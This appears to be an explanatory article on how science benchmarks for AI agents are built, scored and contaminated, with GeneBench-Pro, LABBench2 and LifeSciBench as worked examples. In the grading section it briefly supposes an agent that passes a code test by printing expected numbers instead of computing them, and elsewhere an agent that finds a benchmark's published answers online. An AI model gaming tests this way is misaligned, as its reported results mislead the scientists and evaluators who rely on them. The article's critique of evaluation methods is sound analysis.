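# Evaluating language models as autonomous research assistants on scientific benchmarks

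## What a research-assistant benchmark tests

A research-assistant benchmark is a standardised test of how well an AI system does scientific tasks, such as reading a figure, cleaning a table of measurements or rebuilding the analysis behind a published paper. Universities and AI companies write these tests. The public mostly sees the results as a single percentage, and readers need some vocabulary to understand what it is a percentage of.

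A language model is a program that is trained on enormous amounts of text and produces text in reply to a request. An agent is a language model that works in steps, using tools such as a code interpreter or web search. It writes code, runs it, reads the output and picks the next step, and may repeat this for hours. The software around the model, called the scaffold (often also "harness"), provides the tools, memory and instructions. According to *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from the large AI developer Anthropic, evaluating "an agent" means evaluating the model and the scaffold together. The public ranking for Terminal-Bench-Science, a benchmark led by Stanford researchers, therefore lists each model with a scaffold, such as Claude Opus 5 with Claude Code and GPT-5.6 Sol with Codex.

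### From a task to a score

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed scoring method, which lets people compare models. An invented benchmark with two tasks is enough to show how scores are calculated.

In the first task, the model receives a spreadsheet of yeast growth measured overnight in a plate with 96 small wells, half of which contain a drug. It must say how much the drug slows growth and whether the lab should continue with it. The scientist who wrote the task knows that the wells along the edge of the plate dried out overnight and that most of the drugged wells are there. An analyst who notices this and excludes the edge wells gets a slowdown of about 20% instead of 45%.

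The answer is free text, so the scientist also writes a rubric, a list of criteria that are each worth points. This rubric gives three points for identifying the drying, three for excluding the edge wells, two for an estimate between 15% and 25%, and two for advising a repeat with the drug spread evenly over the plate. Either a person or a judge model, which is a language model that grades another model's answer, applies the rubric. An answer counts as a success if it earns at least 70% of the points, which is the pass mark.

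Each attempt at a task is a trial. Models give different answers on different runs, so testers usually run several trials. Suppose a model earns 8, 5 and 10 points in three trials of the yeast task and passes two of them. In the 5-point trial, it identified the drying and advised a repeat, but still calculated the slowdown from all the wells. On the second task, the model earns 6 points in every trial and never passes.

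The pass rate is the share of trials that count as a success, averaged over tasks. It is 67% on one task and 0% on the other, for an average of 33%. The mean score is the average share of points earned with partial credit, which is 77% and 60%, for an average of 68%. The same six answers can therefore be correctly reported as about a third or about two thirds. Real benchmarks have the same structure on a larger scale. OpenAI's *Introducing LifeSciBench* (2026) describes 750 tasks with an average of 25 rubric criteria each and a pass mark of 70%, and the company reports both a pass rate and a mean score.

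### Three sizes of test

The smallest kind of test consists of one question and one answer. LifeSciBench is a current example. Such questions can still be difficult, since the average LifeSciBench task takes about four steps of reasoning, and more than half of the tasks come with a figure, data file or other document that the model has to interpret.

The next size of task is a piece of a workflow that would occupy an expert for hours. The agent gets data files and a computer, and must produce a result. In GeneBench-Pro, a set of 129 problems from genetics and neighbouring fields, the agent receives a messy simulated dataset, a short description of the experiment and the name of a quantity to estimate. OpenAI's *Introducing GeneBench-Pro* (2026) estimates that a typical problem would take an expert 20 to 40 hours. That figure comes from a survey of the scientists who reviewed the problems,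 not from timed work. The upper limit of this size is imprecise, since forty hours is a full working week.

The largest tests require agents to carry out a whole study, which would take a person days or weeks. In *BixBench3* (Koch, Wassie and colleagues, 2026), agents redo the analyses of 20 published biology studies from the raw data.

A longer task can leave the model with fewer decisions, so the three sizes don't rank tasks by how independently the model must work. The instructions for a BixBench3 task specify the tools, settings and filtering rules the agent should apply. GeneBench-Pro's problems are smaller but leave the choice of method to the model.

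### Assistant and autonomous researcher

Autonomy here means how many research decisions the model makes without human direction. An assistant carries out work that a scientist specifies and checks, whereas an autonomous researcher chooses the question, method and next step, and decides whether a result is sound.

OpenAI draws nearly this line for its own systems. In *Research acceleration* (2026), the company announced that it had an automated "research intern", meaning a system that completes clearly specified research tasks under human direction, some of which would take a skilled researcher several days. Its next goal, for March 2028, is an automated researcher, which Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, describes as a system that could set its own research questions and run experiments with less supervision. By this definition, an intern can work for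 days and still be an assistant, because people choose what it works on and judge the results.

*The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026) describes two kinds of system between the two ends. An agentic system plans and carries out multi-step computational work. A self-driving laboratory selects, runs and analyses physical experiments, but only within a domain that people have defined. King keeps the term "AI Scientist" for a system that also forms hypotheses and revises them when results come in, and he doesn't think writing a research paper is enough to qualify. The system doesn't have to use a language model either. His own example is Adam, a robot of the 2000s that formed hypotheses about yeast genes, chose experiments to distinguish between those hypotheses, ran the experiments physically and updated its probabilities.

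A more useful way to cut the matter, at least for reading benchmarks, comes from Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Research Agents*, who split autonomy into five parts:

- initiative: who selects the problem or the next action
- judgment: who decides whether a finding is new, valid and well enough supported
- execution: whether the system runs tools and experiments without approval at each step
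- iteration: whether it revises hypotheses in response to results
- accountability: whether its developers disclose the records that would let others check the work

An agent that analyses the yeast data overnight, unsupervised, has a lot of autonomy in carrying out tasks, but the lab is relying on its scientific judgment only if it acts on the agent's conclusion without checking the wells. Ding and colleagues stress that a system can automate research tasks without automating scientific judgment.

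Several authors reduce all this to numbered levels, which should be treated with some caution. *The AI Scientist*, a 2024 program that generates ideas, runs code and writes up the results, is at level 4 on Ding and colleagues' scale because its results feed back into its next step. *AutoResearch AI* (2026) places it at level 2 because people still have the authority to verify and accept what it produces. Both placements are reasonable because the scales measure different things. People can also disagree when using the same scale. When a second person, working only from abstracts, re-coded ten systems for Ding and colleagues, the two coders agreed on the autonomy level half the time.

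### Which stages of research the tests cover

Research has several stages but rarely moves through them in order. The table shows the yeast example at each stage and who does the work in a typical benchmark.

| Stage | In the yeast example | In a typical benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Is this drug worth studying against fungal infections? | The task's author chooses it |
| Hypothesis | The drug blocks an enzyme that yeast needs to grow | The author supplies it, or the task has none |
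| Design | Doses, number of wells, where each dose goes | Mostly the author |
| Execution | Growing the yeast, running the code | The model runs code; the physical work is already over |
| Analysis | Estimating the slowdown | The model |
| Checking | Finding the dried-out wells, deciding whether the result holds | Partly the model; the answer key has the last word |
| Reporting | Writing the paper | The model gives a short answer or a data file |

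Other authors divide the process differently. OpenAI sorts its researchers' use of agents into six phases borrowed from the research group Epoch AI: decide, design, build, run, analyse and communicate. *ARE-bench* (2026), which takes its tasks from researchers' real work sessions, has seven stages, from literature survey to writing, with no separate stage for choosing the question.

However research is divided into stages, most benchmarks test the middle ones. *SciWorkBench* (2026) describes the usual pattern as a cleaned or artificial input, one well-defined analysis step and an answer. *InquiTree* (2026) more sharply criticizes tests built around running code for usually fixing the scientific goal beforehand, "casting the agent as a technician rather than an autonomous investigator". In benchmarks for the early stages, the model typically writes down an idea or a plan that nobody carries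 out.

Benchmarks test coding and execution more thoroughly than hypothesis generation, largely because a test needs answers that can be checked. Graders can run code and compare an estimate with the known value. A new hypothesis is a claim about something nobody knows yet, so when it is proposed, graders can only give their opinion of how novel and plausible it sounds. Ding and colleagues find that checks are firmest for coding and execution and weakest for deciding what is worth studying or whether a result is real. Those decisions separate an autonomous researcher from an assistant, so benchmarks give the least evidence about the abilities that a claim of autonomy most depends on.

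Some newer tests cover more than the middle stages of research. GeneBench-Pro gives the model a question and leaves it to find the faults in the data and choose a method. *DISCERN* (2026) includes data with planted defects, along with clean datasets as controls to catch agents that reject good data too readily. LifeSciBench covers seven kinds of work, from handling evidence to scientific communication, but the tasks are spread unevenly, with only nine of the 750 on communication. Each task also stands alone, so the model never uses one result to plan the next experiment.

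Terminal-Bench-Science adopts this restriction as a matter of policy. The goal is for agents to take over technically demanding, time-consuming work while scientists keep the research questions, the hypotheses, the interpretation and validation of results, and the communication of findings. A perfect score would be evidence of an excellent assistant.

### Why knowledge questions gave way to research tasks

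A few years ago most of these distinctions would have mattered little, because science tests for language models were essentially exams. In July 2024, when the research organisation FutureHouse released *LAB-Bench*, a set of biology questions, its head wrote that most science evaluations still measured knowledge (Rodriques, 2024). *LAB-Bench* was meant to measure whether models could do the tasks that make up research. Rodriques called human-level scores on it necessary but not sufficient for a useful scientific assistant.

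Exams then stopped distinguishing between strong models, as scores on GPQA, a well-known set of graduate-level science questions, approached the maximum. Models had also begun using tools. Koch and colleagues, using figures from the evaluation organisation METR and other sources, estimate that the longest tasks models could complete grew from minutes of human work in 2024 to 16 hours or more in 2026. Multiple-choice questions cannot measure the ability to complete such long tasks.

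The work that scientists wanted to hand over had also changed. *GeneBench-Pro* (Li and Ho, 2026) cites genomics reviews which argue that data analysis, rather than data collection, has become the field's bottleneck. The scarce skill is judging what the data can support, which measurements to trust, and when to abandon the first plan. Textbook knowledge doesn't guarantee that skill, since someone who knows yeast biology well can still mistakenly include dried-out wells in an average.

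### From "passed this task" to "can do research"

A research task resembles research more closely than an exam question does, so a score on one is better evidence for a claim about science, though not enough on its own. For the trial that earned 8 points on the yeast task to show that the model can do research, the task's answer key has to be right, and the grader has to have applied it correctly. The model must be able to repeat the success on this task and on similar tasks it hasn't seen. To claim that it matches a scientist, scientists must have attempted the same work under comparable conditions. Its performance has to hold up when nobody has chosen the question and prepared the files, and over a whole study, where an early mistake spoils the work that follows. The result also has to be useful in a working laboratory.

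Philosophers of science have begun to examine this kind of argument. In *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025) distinguish inferences from a score to performance on further items of the same kind, to performance on other benchmarks, to general ability, and to a decision about use, each with its own conditions. Even the first, in its standard form, assumes that the test items are independent of the model and are a large enough random sample of the work in question.

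Research benchmarks rarely use a representative sample of scientific work. Terminal-Bench-Science selected 70 tasks from 920 proposals, and its reviewers rejected tasks that leading systems already solve easily. This is a sensible way to build a hard test, but the resulting pass rate probably understates the share of ordinary scientific work an agent can do.

Rankings of models may carry over to new test data better than their scores do. Freiesleben and Zezulka discuss an experiment in which researchers rebuilt ImageNet, an image-recognition benchmark, with new pictures. Models did 11% to 14% worse on the new set, but their ranking stayed the same. It is less clear whether rankings of research agents are as stable, because research tasks differ from one another far more than photographs do.

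Reynolds (2026) adds, in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, that an argument can fail even when each finding behind it is sound, because the findings may not connect. Suppose one team shows that a model passes yeast-data tasks in two trials out of three, and another shows that biologists who use a commercial assistant and check its output finish their analyses sooner. Because the first finding is about a model working alone with prepared files and the second is about biologists using a product, together they don't show that a model can study yeast by itself.

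## Turning research work into tasks that can be checked

Research data usually allow more than one defensible analysis, and the results can differ, but a test needs an answer that a grader can mark right or wrong. The rubric for the yeast plate, for example, gives points for excluding the dried-out edge wells and for reporting a slowdown between 15% and 25%. Another biologist might keep those wells, correct each reading for the lost liquid, and get 27%. There is nothing wrong with that analysis, but it would lose five of the ten points and fail.

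The problem gets worse as tasks get longer. Li and Ho point out that at every step of an analysis, a model may make a sound choice the benchmark's designer never considered, so pass rates fall as the number of steps grows, however good the model is. Suppose competent analysts agree with the designer four times in five at each step. About half of them would still match the answer key after three steps (0.8³ ≈ 0.51), and about a quarter after six (0.8⁶ ≈ 0.26). Such a benchmark would look very hard, but much of the difficulty would come from disagreement between competent people. OpenAI notes the opposite fault, in which the accepted range is so wide that an agent can make fundamental errors and still pass.

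Some benchmark designers write questions narrow enough to have only one answer. FrontierScience, a set of expert-written science problems, uses this approach, though OpenAI acknowledges that such constrained problems don't capture everything scientists do. GeneBench-Pro leaves the analysis open and controls the data instead.

### How GeneBench-Pro gets one answer out of messy data

Li and Ho begin with a kind of analysis that geneticists do in practice and a quantity that would inform a decision, such as whether to pursue a gene as a drug target. They avoid textbook examples and well-known papers because a model may remember the answers. They then simulate the data, including its faults. Because they created the data, they know every cause of its patterns, which nobody fully knows for a real dataset, and they can adjust how strongly each fault distorts the result.

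When a task uses simulated data, the correct answer is the value that a sound analysis recovers from the files, which can differ from the value set in the simulator. If a program simulates 100 tosses of a fair coin and gets 54 heads, an analyst who sees only the tosses should estimate 54%. Marking that estimate wrong because the program used 50% would penalise the analyst for random variation.

Each prompt states the scientific question, defines the quantity and specifies the format of the answer, but leaves out the method. Li and Ho call this a minimum viable prompt. It needs enough detail to rule out a second defensible answer, but not so much that the task becomes following instructions. Each prompt also falsely states that the data came from a real experiment and that the quality of the reasoning will count toward the grade. The data come from a simulator, and the grading script checks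 only the answers.

Most of the difficulty lies in what Li and Ho (2026) call decision points. These are steps where a plausible wrong choice changes the rest of the analysis, but the files hold enough evidence for a careful analyst to choose correctly. *GeneBench*, their paper on the test's predecessor, excludes file handling and minor tuning from the count. Problems have 3 to 13 decision points, with a median of 6. Each depends on the ones before it, so an early mistake carries through to the final number.

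To make sure that a model fails if it misses a real problem, the designers repeat the analysis with a step missing, or with a plausible but mistaken method in its place, and confirm that the result falls well outside the accepted range. Researchers call this an ablation. To avoid penalizing a model for a defensible choice, the designers also vary choices that are partly arbitrary, such as the exact cut-off for a low-quality sample, and confirm that nearby reasonable cut-offs lead to the same grade.

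This works only for the routes that the designers think of, so they also had eleven outside experts, from graduate students to professors, review 84 candidate problems. One reviewer found that the answer key for a problem presented as a standard genetic method came from a different, home-made calculation, so a model that used the real method could have failed. Another identified a defensible way of carrying uncertainty about a person's ancestry into the final estimate, and Li and Ho changed the grading to accept it. They withdrew two of the reviewed problems because of fatal faults. The other 47 problems in the final set had no outside review, and at least one of them probably has a similar fault.

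### A worked problem: the risk after a negative test

Li and Ho explain in detail a problem about a recessive condition linked to a gene they call DRX1. A child can have the condition only if both parents are carriers, and then the chance is one in four. One member of a couple has African ancestry and a negative carrier test, and the other comes from a list of potential partners. The agent must estimate the remaining risk, along with four intermediate quantities.

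It gets five tables: the screened adults, the potential partners, control samples with known carrier status, a description of the genetic variants in the test, and the raw measurements.

The agent must first identify the carriers in the data. One relevant variant is a missing piece of the gene, which lowers the measured amount of DNA there. Some samples give a similar signal because of a look-alike stretch of DNA, and the agent must exclude them. It must also count two markers only once when they sit on the same copy of a chromosome.

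Next, the agent has to work out from the controls how often the test misses a carrier. The miss rate depends on ancestry, laboratory batch and type of variant, and the test is poor at detecting the deletion in people of African ancestry. An agent that pools all the controls will therefore overestimate the test's reliability for this person.

The size of that error follows from Bayes' rule. Let *f* be the share of carriers in the group and *s* the share of carriers whom the test detects. If false positives are negligible, the chance that someone with a negative result is still a carrier is

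*f*(1 − *s*) / [*f*(1 − *s*) + (1 − *f*)].

Suppose 10% of the group are carriers. After a negative result, a person's risk of being a carrier is 1.1% if the test detects 90% of carriers, and 3.7% if it detects 65%.

In the last step, the agent has to answer a question about everyone on the partner list. Only some of them have test results, and those people are not typical of the list, so the agent has to adjust for the difference. The obvious method, a simple average over the tested partners, gives the wrong answer.

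The couple's risk is then the first person's remaining risk times the carrier frequency among partners times one quarter. The correct values are 3.96% for the remaining risk and 0.277%, or about 1 in 360, for the couple, which imply that about 28% of the listed partners are carriers. A trial passes only if every graded number is within its tolerance, so an agent that gets everything right except the partner average scores the same as one that fails at the first step. Li and Ho defend this by arguing that an agent that returns the wrong final number has not automated the analysis.

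### What models scored, and where they went wrong

In June 2026 GPT-5.6 Sol, then OpenAI's strongest model, had a pass rate of 28.7% at its highest reasoning setting and 3.7% with reasoning set to "none". Sol Pro, a variant that Li and Ho report separately, reached 31.5%. Claude Opus 4.8 was the best model from another company at 16.0%, followed by Gemini 3.5 Flash at 8.1%. The agents worked without internet access, and most models had ten attempts at each problem.

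The average combines very different problems. Of the 129 problems, Sol never solved 59 and solved 39 at least half the time. A lab with a problem like those 39 could find Sol useful, but the average doesn't show which kind of problem a lab has.

These scores will date quickly. GPT-5.2 had scored 4.9%, and OpenAI wrote in June that models might saturate the benchmark by the end of the year at the current pace. The company has since released GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2, so the 28.7% score from mid-2026 is a poor guide to what models can do now.

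Li and Ho's account of how models fail may stay useful longer. They find that models often detect a warning sign but either don't act on it or fix only the immediate problem, continuing with the original plan when they should have changed it. The 5-point trial of the yeast task went wrong in this way.

In one example, a laboratory uses six fragments of a protein to estimate how much of it is in blood samples. GPT-5.5 discarded four faulty calibration runs, corrected for differences between measurement plates, and averaged all six fragments. GPT-5.6 Sol did the same cleaning, but then checked how each fragment varied with people's genes. Two fragments disagreed with the rest, so Sol correctly averaged only the other four. In another problem, about a drug with a delayed effect, both models accounted for the delay, but only Sol accounted for how patients' changing biomarker levels influenced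 who got the drug.

Li and Ho base this diagnosis on their reading of selected runs, mostly comparisons of two OpenAI models, and on what the models reported about their reasoning. This evidence suggests a mechanism but doesn't show how common it is. Lex Flagel, an outside reviewer, placed the weakness slightly earlier in the process. In comments that OpenAI published, he wrote that most agents seemed to fail on discrepancies in the data and weren't cautious enough about them. On either account, a scientist who sees a warning in an agent's report shouldn't assume that the agent dealt with it.

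Simulated data have drawbacks too. Li and Ho acknowledge that GeneBench-Pro doesn't reproduce the missing documentation, scale or irregularities of real studies. With real data, an honest analyst sometimes has to report that the answer depends on which of two reasonable methods they choose. GeneBench-Pro can't give a model credit for recognising such cases, because its designers worked hard to remove them.

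### Laboratory questions: LAB-Bench and LABBench2

A failed laboratory procedure is much harder to simulate than a table of genetic data, so designers of laboratory tests look for checkable answers elsewhere. LAB-Bench, which Rodriques announced in 2024 with 2,457 questions in eight categories, used multiple choice. This makes grading trivial, but it also lets a model guess or work backwards from the options, neither of which is possible at the bench. The questions also left out steps that research requires. For example, a question about a figure came with the figure, whereas a scientist would first have to find the right paper.

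By 2026, models had nearly saturated parts of LAB-Bench. Its successor, *LABBench2* (Laurent, Bou and colleagues, 2026), has open answers and about 1,900 tasks covering papers, patents, clinical trials, databases, laboratory protocols and DNA sequences.

The team makes the answers checkable in several ways. For protocol questions, experts add an error to a working procedure, such as a wrong incubation temperature, then describe the bad result that would follow and ask for the cause. They know the answer because they introduced the error, much as GeneBench-Pro's designers know the faults in their data.

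Some of the DNA tasks have more than one correct answer. PCR, the standard method for copying a stretch of DNA, needs two short pieces of DNA called primers to mark the ends of the stretch, and many different pairs would work. Laurent and colleagues wrote a program that simulates the PCR with the primers the model designed. For cloning tasks, in which the model plans how to assemble a new piece of DNA, another program checks the complete plan. Checking designs this way is probably the best way to grade tasks with several defensible answers, because any design that works can pass, but it is possible only where a program can tell whether a design works.

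The team tests scientific judgment using 100 published reviews of medical evidence in which expert panels excluded certain studies and gave their reasons. They ask the model why the panel excluded a particular study. A weak study can have more than one flaw, so a model might name a real flaw and still miss the panel's reason.

Many of the 1,900 tasks are variations of one another. The 303 figure tasks are 101 figures in three versions each, and the table tasks also come in three versions. The 400 sequence tasks come from 20 templates with 20 variations each. Only 14 tasks involve full cloning plans, which come closest to designing an experiment. A model's overall average would therefore depend heavily on reading and sequence handling, and very little on planning.

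Every model was less accurate on LABBench2 than on LAB-Bench, on every kind of task the two tests share. Laurent and colleagues report the drop as a 26% to 46% difference in accuracy, which almost certainly means percentage points. A drop of 26 points would take a model from 80% to 54%, whereas a relative drop of 26% would take it to 59%.

The models were the same in both tests. Laurent and colleagues attribute the gap to open answers and more realistic settings. Both surely matter, but the comparison can't separate their effects from two more mundane causes. Blind guessing earns 25% on questions with four options, an advantage that open questions remove. The LAB-Bench questions were also nearly two years old, so some may have been in the models' training data.

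The three versions of the figure tasks allow a cleaner comparison. The first gives the model the image, the second gives it the whole paper as a PDF, and the third gives it only the question, so it must also find the paper. Scores fell at each step. Models were impressively good at reading a figure they were given, and their scores dropped most when they had to find the right source and then the right place in it. Specialised databases were among the hardest sources, even for models with web search. The tests used models from around the end of 2025, such as Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and newer models may well search better.

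### Raw results from the bench, and what a file leaves out

Scientists choose the figures they publish to make a point clearly, so those figures poorly represent what they see in the laboratory. Everyday work in a wet lab, where people handle physical samples, includes failed experiments, ambiguous images and conflicting observations. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduced BioBasicsBench in November 2026 to test models on this kind of work. The benchmark has 100 routine tasks built on raw experimental data.

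OpenAI worked with the enzyme-design company Ligo to draw the tasks from real experiments, according to *AI科学家的最后一关* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet DeepTech. The model has to interpret plates of bacterial colonies, microscope images, instrument readings and gels, which separate DNA or protein fragments into bands by size. OpenAI describes improvements from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra, as well as areas where models still fall short.

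A raw gel image is more realistic than a published one, but somebody else still prepared the samples, loaded the gel and decided when to photograph it. If a band is too faint to read, a scientist can run the gel again, whereas the model has to answer from the image. A person at the bench also notices things that are never recorded. For example, whoever lifted the yeast plate out of the incubator might have seen that the edge wells were low.

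In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans describe manual know-how that comes only from hands-on experience, and they think text-based help can go only so far without it. They also point to wrong advice, which the models often gave in the transcripts they analysed from a 2025 study of beginners working with language models. A file-based test can detect bad advice, but it can't show whether a person or a robot could carry out good advice.

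Most benchmarks also leave out the time that real experiments take. Their experiments use few resources and return results at once, while a laboratory experiment can take months, tie up scarce equipment and leave no chance to undo a mistake. *SlowLab* (Feng, 2026) tests agents under these constraints in a simulation. An agent has one year and four greenhouse compartments. It decides which climate settings to try and when, whether to stop a crop, and which measurements to read as the plants grow. At the end it recommends one policy, which a separate program scores in new weather.

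On 48 simulated sites, three low-cost language models ended up near growers' standard setting. A conventional statistical method that started from that setting did clearly better. The models planted everything in two batches at the same times, so nothing they measured during a season changed what they planted. But in-season measurements didn't improve the result of any method Feng tried, so the models' weaker results seem to come more from where they started and which experiments they chose than from another failure to act on what they observed. The study tested only low-cost models, so it doesn't show how the strongest ones would do.

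### Contamination

A model may also have access to the answer, a problem called contamination. If its training text includes a test's questions and answers, or a discussion of them, the model can recall the answer without doing the analysis, and its score overstates how well it would do on a new problem. Contamination can also happen during the test, when an agent with web access finds the answer in the study behind the task or in a published copy of the benchmark.

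For research tasks, it isn't always clear what counts as cheating. Many LABBench2 questions require the agent to find a particular paper, so blocking web access would remove the task. But the team has also published its question set on Hugging Face, a website for sharing datasets. An agent that found it there could skip the search and reading that the question is supposed to test, and nobody could tell from the score alone.

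Writing new problems is the most direct defence. GeneBench-Pro's problems are simulations, so there is no original study to find, and its agents have no internet access anyway. Models could still be trained on the problems once they are public, so Li and Ho released only ten, with their data, graders and explanations. They gave 50 to Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company, and OpenAI keeps the other 69.

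Splitting a benchmark like this also lets testers check for contamination. If a later model improves much more on the public problems than on the held-out ones, it has probably learned the public ones. At release, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 24.0% on the ten public problems, with a margin of 23 points either way, and 28.7% on the full set. Ten problems are enough to show scientists what the test is like, but with so wide a margin, testers could detect only a very large jump and would miss moderate leakage.

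It matters who holds a benchmark's held-out tasks. OpenAI wrote GeneBench-Pro, keeps most of its problems private and sells several of the top-ranked models, so others have to trust that its developers don't train models toward the test. Placing 50 problems in outside custody lets an independent company run the models, which guards against selective reporting, but OpenAI still knows those problems. An outside tester also has to send the questions to the model company's servers whenever it can't run a model on its own machines.

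Scores from that outside set can't be compared directly with the published headline figures, because Li and Ho gave priority to difficult problems when they chose it. GPT-5.6 Sol's headline score is 28.7%, but it scores 16.3% on the outside set. Claude Opus 4.8 falls from 16.0% to 4.8%. A new model that gets 20% from Artificial Analysis has therefore beaten Sol, even though 20% is below Sol's headline score.

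Unpublished laboratory records are another source of fresh tasks. Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026), in *LabBench*, built 20 held-out tasks from the records of real laboratories. Their test is unrelated to FutureHouse's, despite the name. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, quotes OpenAI's description of an internal test called Bio-Probe, in which a model estimates how likely an experiment is to support a hypothesis. Its 21 experimental results come from seven academics who hadn't yet shared them publicly. No model could have read about these results in a paper, but that changes once the scientists publish them. The supply of unpublished results is also small, which makes scores imprecise.

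### Choosing tasks that models fail

Terminal-Bench-Science and other benchmarks screen out easy tasks. Designers often test draft tasks on current models, then discard or harden the ones that models solve. Reilly and colleagues, for example, rework any task that a model passes trivially.

Discarding tasks that current models already solve can lower scores drastically. Suppose designers collect 100 realistic tasks and the best current model solves 60. If they discard those 60 and publish the rest, the model will start close to zero on the new benchmark, even though it can do more than half of the tasks the designers first thought worth testing. It probably won't score exactly zero, because models vary from run to run and it will have failed some of the remaining tasks in the trial that it usually solves.

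The April 2026 version of GeneBench had 103 problems. For GeneBench-Pro, Li and Ho dropped three of them, redesigned 54 and made them harder, and added 29. The same models scored much lower on GeneBench-Pro.

| Model, at its highest setting | GeneBench, April 2026 | GeneBench-Pro, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 9.4% | 4.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 19.0% | 8.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 25.0% | 12.0% |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 33.2% | 20.5% |

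GPT-5.5's score fell by half in two months because the test changed. On the same problems, GPT-5.6 Sol's pass rate was more than twice GPT-5.5's. Comparing Sol's 28.7% on the new version with GPT-5.5's 25.0% on the old one would make the newer model look barely better.

The choice of model for the trials also matters. OpenAI used its own GPT models to harden GeneBench-Pro's problems and suspected that this might bias the test against them. It reports that competing models at best matched the GPT model of the same period and usually did considerably worse. Any bias is therefore unlikely to have decided the ranking, but it might have reduced the GPT models' lead.

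Keeping only the tasks that a model fails can also raise the share of broken tasks in a benchmark. A good model fails a task whose answer key is wrong, so the task looks usefully hard. If five of 100 candidate tasks have wrong keys and the designers discard the 60 that the model solved, those five make up an eighth of the benchmark, up from a twentieth of the candidates. Problems that no model solves are therefore suspect, and expert review becomes more important as a test gets harder.

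GeneBench-Pro's results provide some evidence that wrong answer keys are not common among the 47 problems that no outsider reviewed. Wrong keys should lower models' scores, but GPT-5.6 Sol scored 34.1% on these problems and 25.7% on the reviewed ones. This evidence is weak because Li and Ho didn't choose the reviewed problems at random, and they had also asked the reviewers for ways to make the problems harder.

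## Grading the answers

When a task has an answer key, a person or a program has to compare the model's answer with it. This is easy when the answer is a single letter or number. More open-ended answers require more interpretation, which makes it easier for the grader to pass a bad answer or fail a good one.

### Answers that a program can check

The strictest method is exact match, in which a program compares the model's answer with the correct one character by character and marks it right or wrong. A correct answer passes even if the model guessed it or reached it through faulty reasoning, but it fails if the model writes it differently from the key. For example, a chemistry problem in OpenAI's FrontierScience has furan-2-carbaldehyde as part of its answer. Chemists usually call this compound furfural, but an exact-match grader would mark "furfural" wrong.

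*FrontierScience* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses a judge model to compare answers, with instructions to accept equivalent names and rearranged formulas. This keeps correct answers from being marked wrong because they are written differently, but the judge may also accept an answer that isn't equivalent.

For a calculated quantity, the grader usually checks whether the number falls within an accepted range, as in GeneBench-Pro. This doesn't test how the model calculated the number. On the yeast plate, an agent that excluded the wrong wells might still get 22% by luck and pass, because the accepted range is 15% to 25%, while the biologist who corrected the edge readings and got 27% would fail.

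The form of the tolerance matters as well as its width. FrontierScience instructs its judge to accept a number that agrees with the reference after rounding to one decimal place, so 6.69 matches 6.7. Taken literally, this rule is too lax for small numbers and too strict for large ones. It accepts 0.01 when the correct value is 0.04, because both round to 0.0, but rejects 6,700 when the correct value is 6,690, an error of only 0.15%. A tolerance set as a percentage of the correct value avoids both problems.

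Some tasks require a working program or a data file instead. The grader then runs a code test, which tries out the submission and returns pass or fail. Suppose the yeast task required a script that calculates the slowdown from any plate. The test would run the script on several other plates whose answers the designers know. A script that always discards the edge wells would pass if every test plate had dried-out edges, even though it would throw away good data from a healthy plate. A correct script could fail because it labelled its result "slowdown_pct" when the test required "slowdown". An agent that can open the test files could also pass by writing a script that prints the expected numbers without calculating anything.

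The program that simulates PCR for LABBench2 is also a code test. Primers that work in its simulation can still fail in a tube.

### Rubrics in LifeSciBench

None of these methods can grade a recommendation or a critique, so designers use rubrics for those. The grader decides which of the rubric's criteria the answer meets, and the score is the share of points earned. An answer can pass by earning many minor points even if it gets the main decision wrong, and a good answer can fail because it leaves out something the rubric's writer expected.

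OpenAI's LifeSciBench uses rubrics to grade all 750 of its tasks. In *LifeSciBench*, Liu, Ho and colleagues report that the rubrics were written by 173 scientists, each with a PhD and at least two years of experience in the biotechnology or pharmaceutical industry. Each criterion should cover a single claim, calculation or decision, and a grader should be able to tell from the answer alone whether it is met. The judge considers each criterion separately.

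The test is single-turn. The model reads the request and any attached files, may browse the web, and submits one answer. The requests are deliberately somewhat open, because LifeSciBench also tests whether a model knows how much detail to give, but the model can't ask what the scientist meant. It has to guess what the rubric contains, and when in doubt it does better to include more. Liu and colleagues write that criteria can penalise an answer, but none of the criteria they print for six example tasks deducts points, so an extra wrong statement in those tasks would usually not lower the score.

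Every task went through at least two rounds of expert review. Among other things, reviewers checked that the rubric didn't include requirements that weren't in the request. One of the printed examples still seems to have such a requirement.

### A cancer task, worked through

The request includes data from a slide of a cervical tumour, showing which genes are active at many small spots. The model must sort the spots into four groups and name the main cell type in each. It must then recommend "the 1–2 most promising targeted therapies" for the patient, which are treatments that attack cells carrying a particular surface protein. For the proteins it recommends as targets, it must also report how common they are inside and outside the tumour, and two statistics comparing these areas.

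The printed criteria add up to 76 points, but the list is incomplete. One protein, F3, is worth three points for being named as a possible target and six more for its figures. Four other proteins are listed with only the three points for being named. According to a caption in the paper's appendix, the criteria for those four proteins' figures were left out. If each protein's figures are worth six points, as F3's are, the total is 100. The rubric for a DNA-assembly task in the same paper also totals 100 once its omitted items are included, although two rubrics printed in full total 72 and 68.

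The table shows how three flawless but different answers would score on the 100-point version.

| Part of the rubric | Points available | Covers all five proteins, recommends no treatment | Recommends one therapy, covers its protein | Recommends two therapies, covers their proteins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cell types in the four groups | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Possible targets and their figures | 45 | 45 | 9 | 18 |
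| Best targets and drugs for this patient | 22 | 0 | 11 | 22 |
| Warning that another type of drug may not work well | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 100 | 75 | 53 | 73 |

With a pass mark of 70%, an answer can pass without recommending any treatment, even though the scientist asked for that decision. An answer that recommends one therapy, as the request allows, fails even if everything in it is correct. The hidden points have little effect on either result. The answer without a recommendation passes as long as each of the four proteins carries at least two hidden points, and the one-therapy answer fails however many they carry.

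Reporting only the figures for the chosen therapy's target is probably the failure that matters more in practice. A model could easily do this by following the request as written, whereas few models would ignore a direct request for a recommendation.

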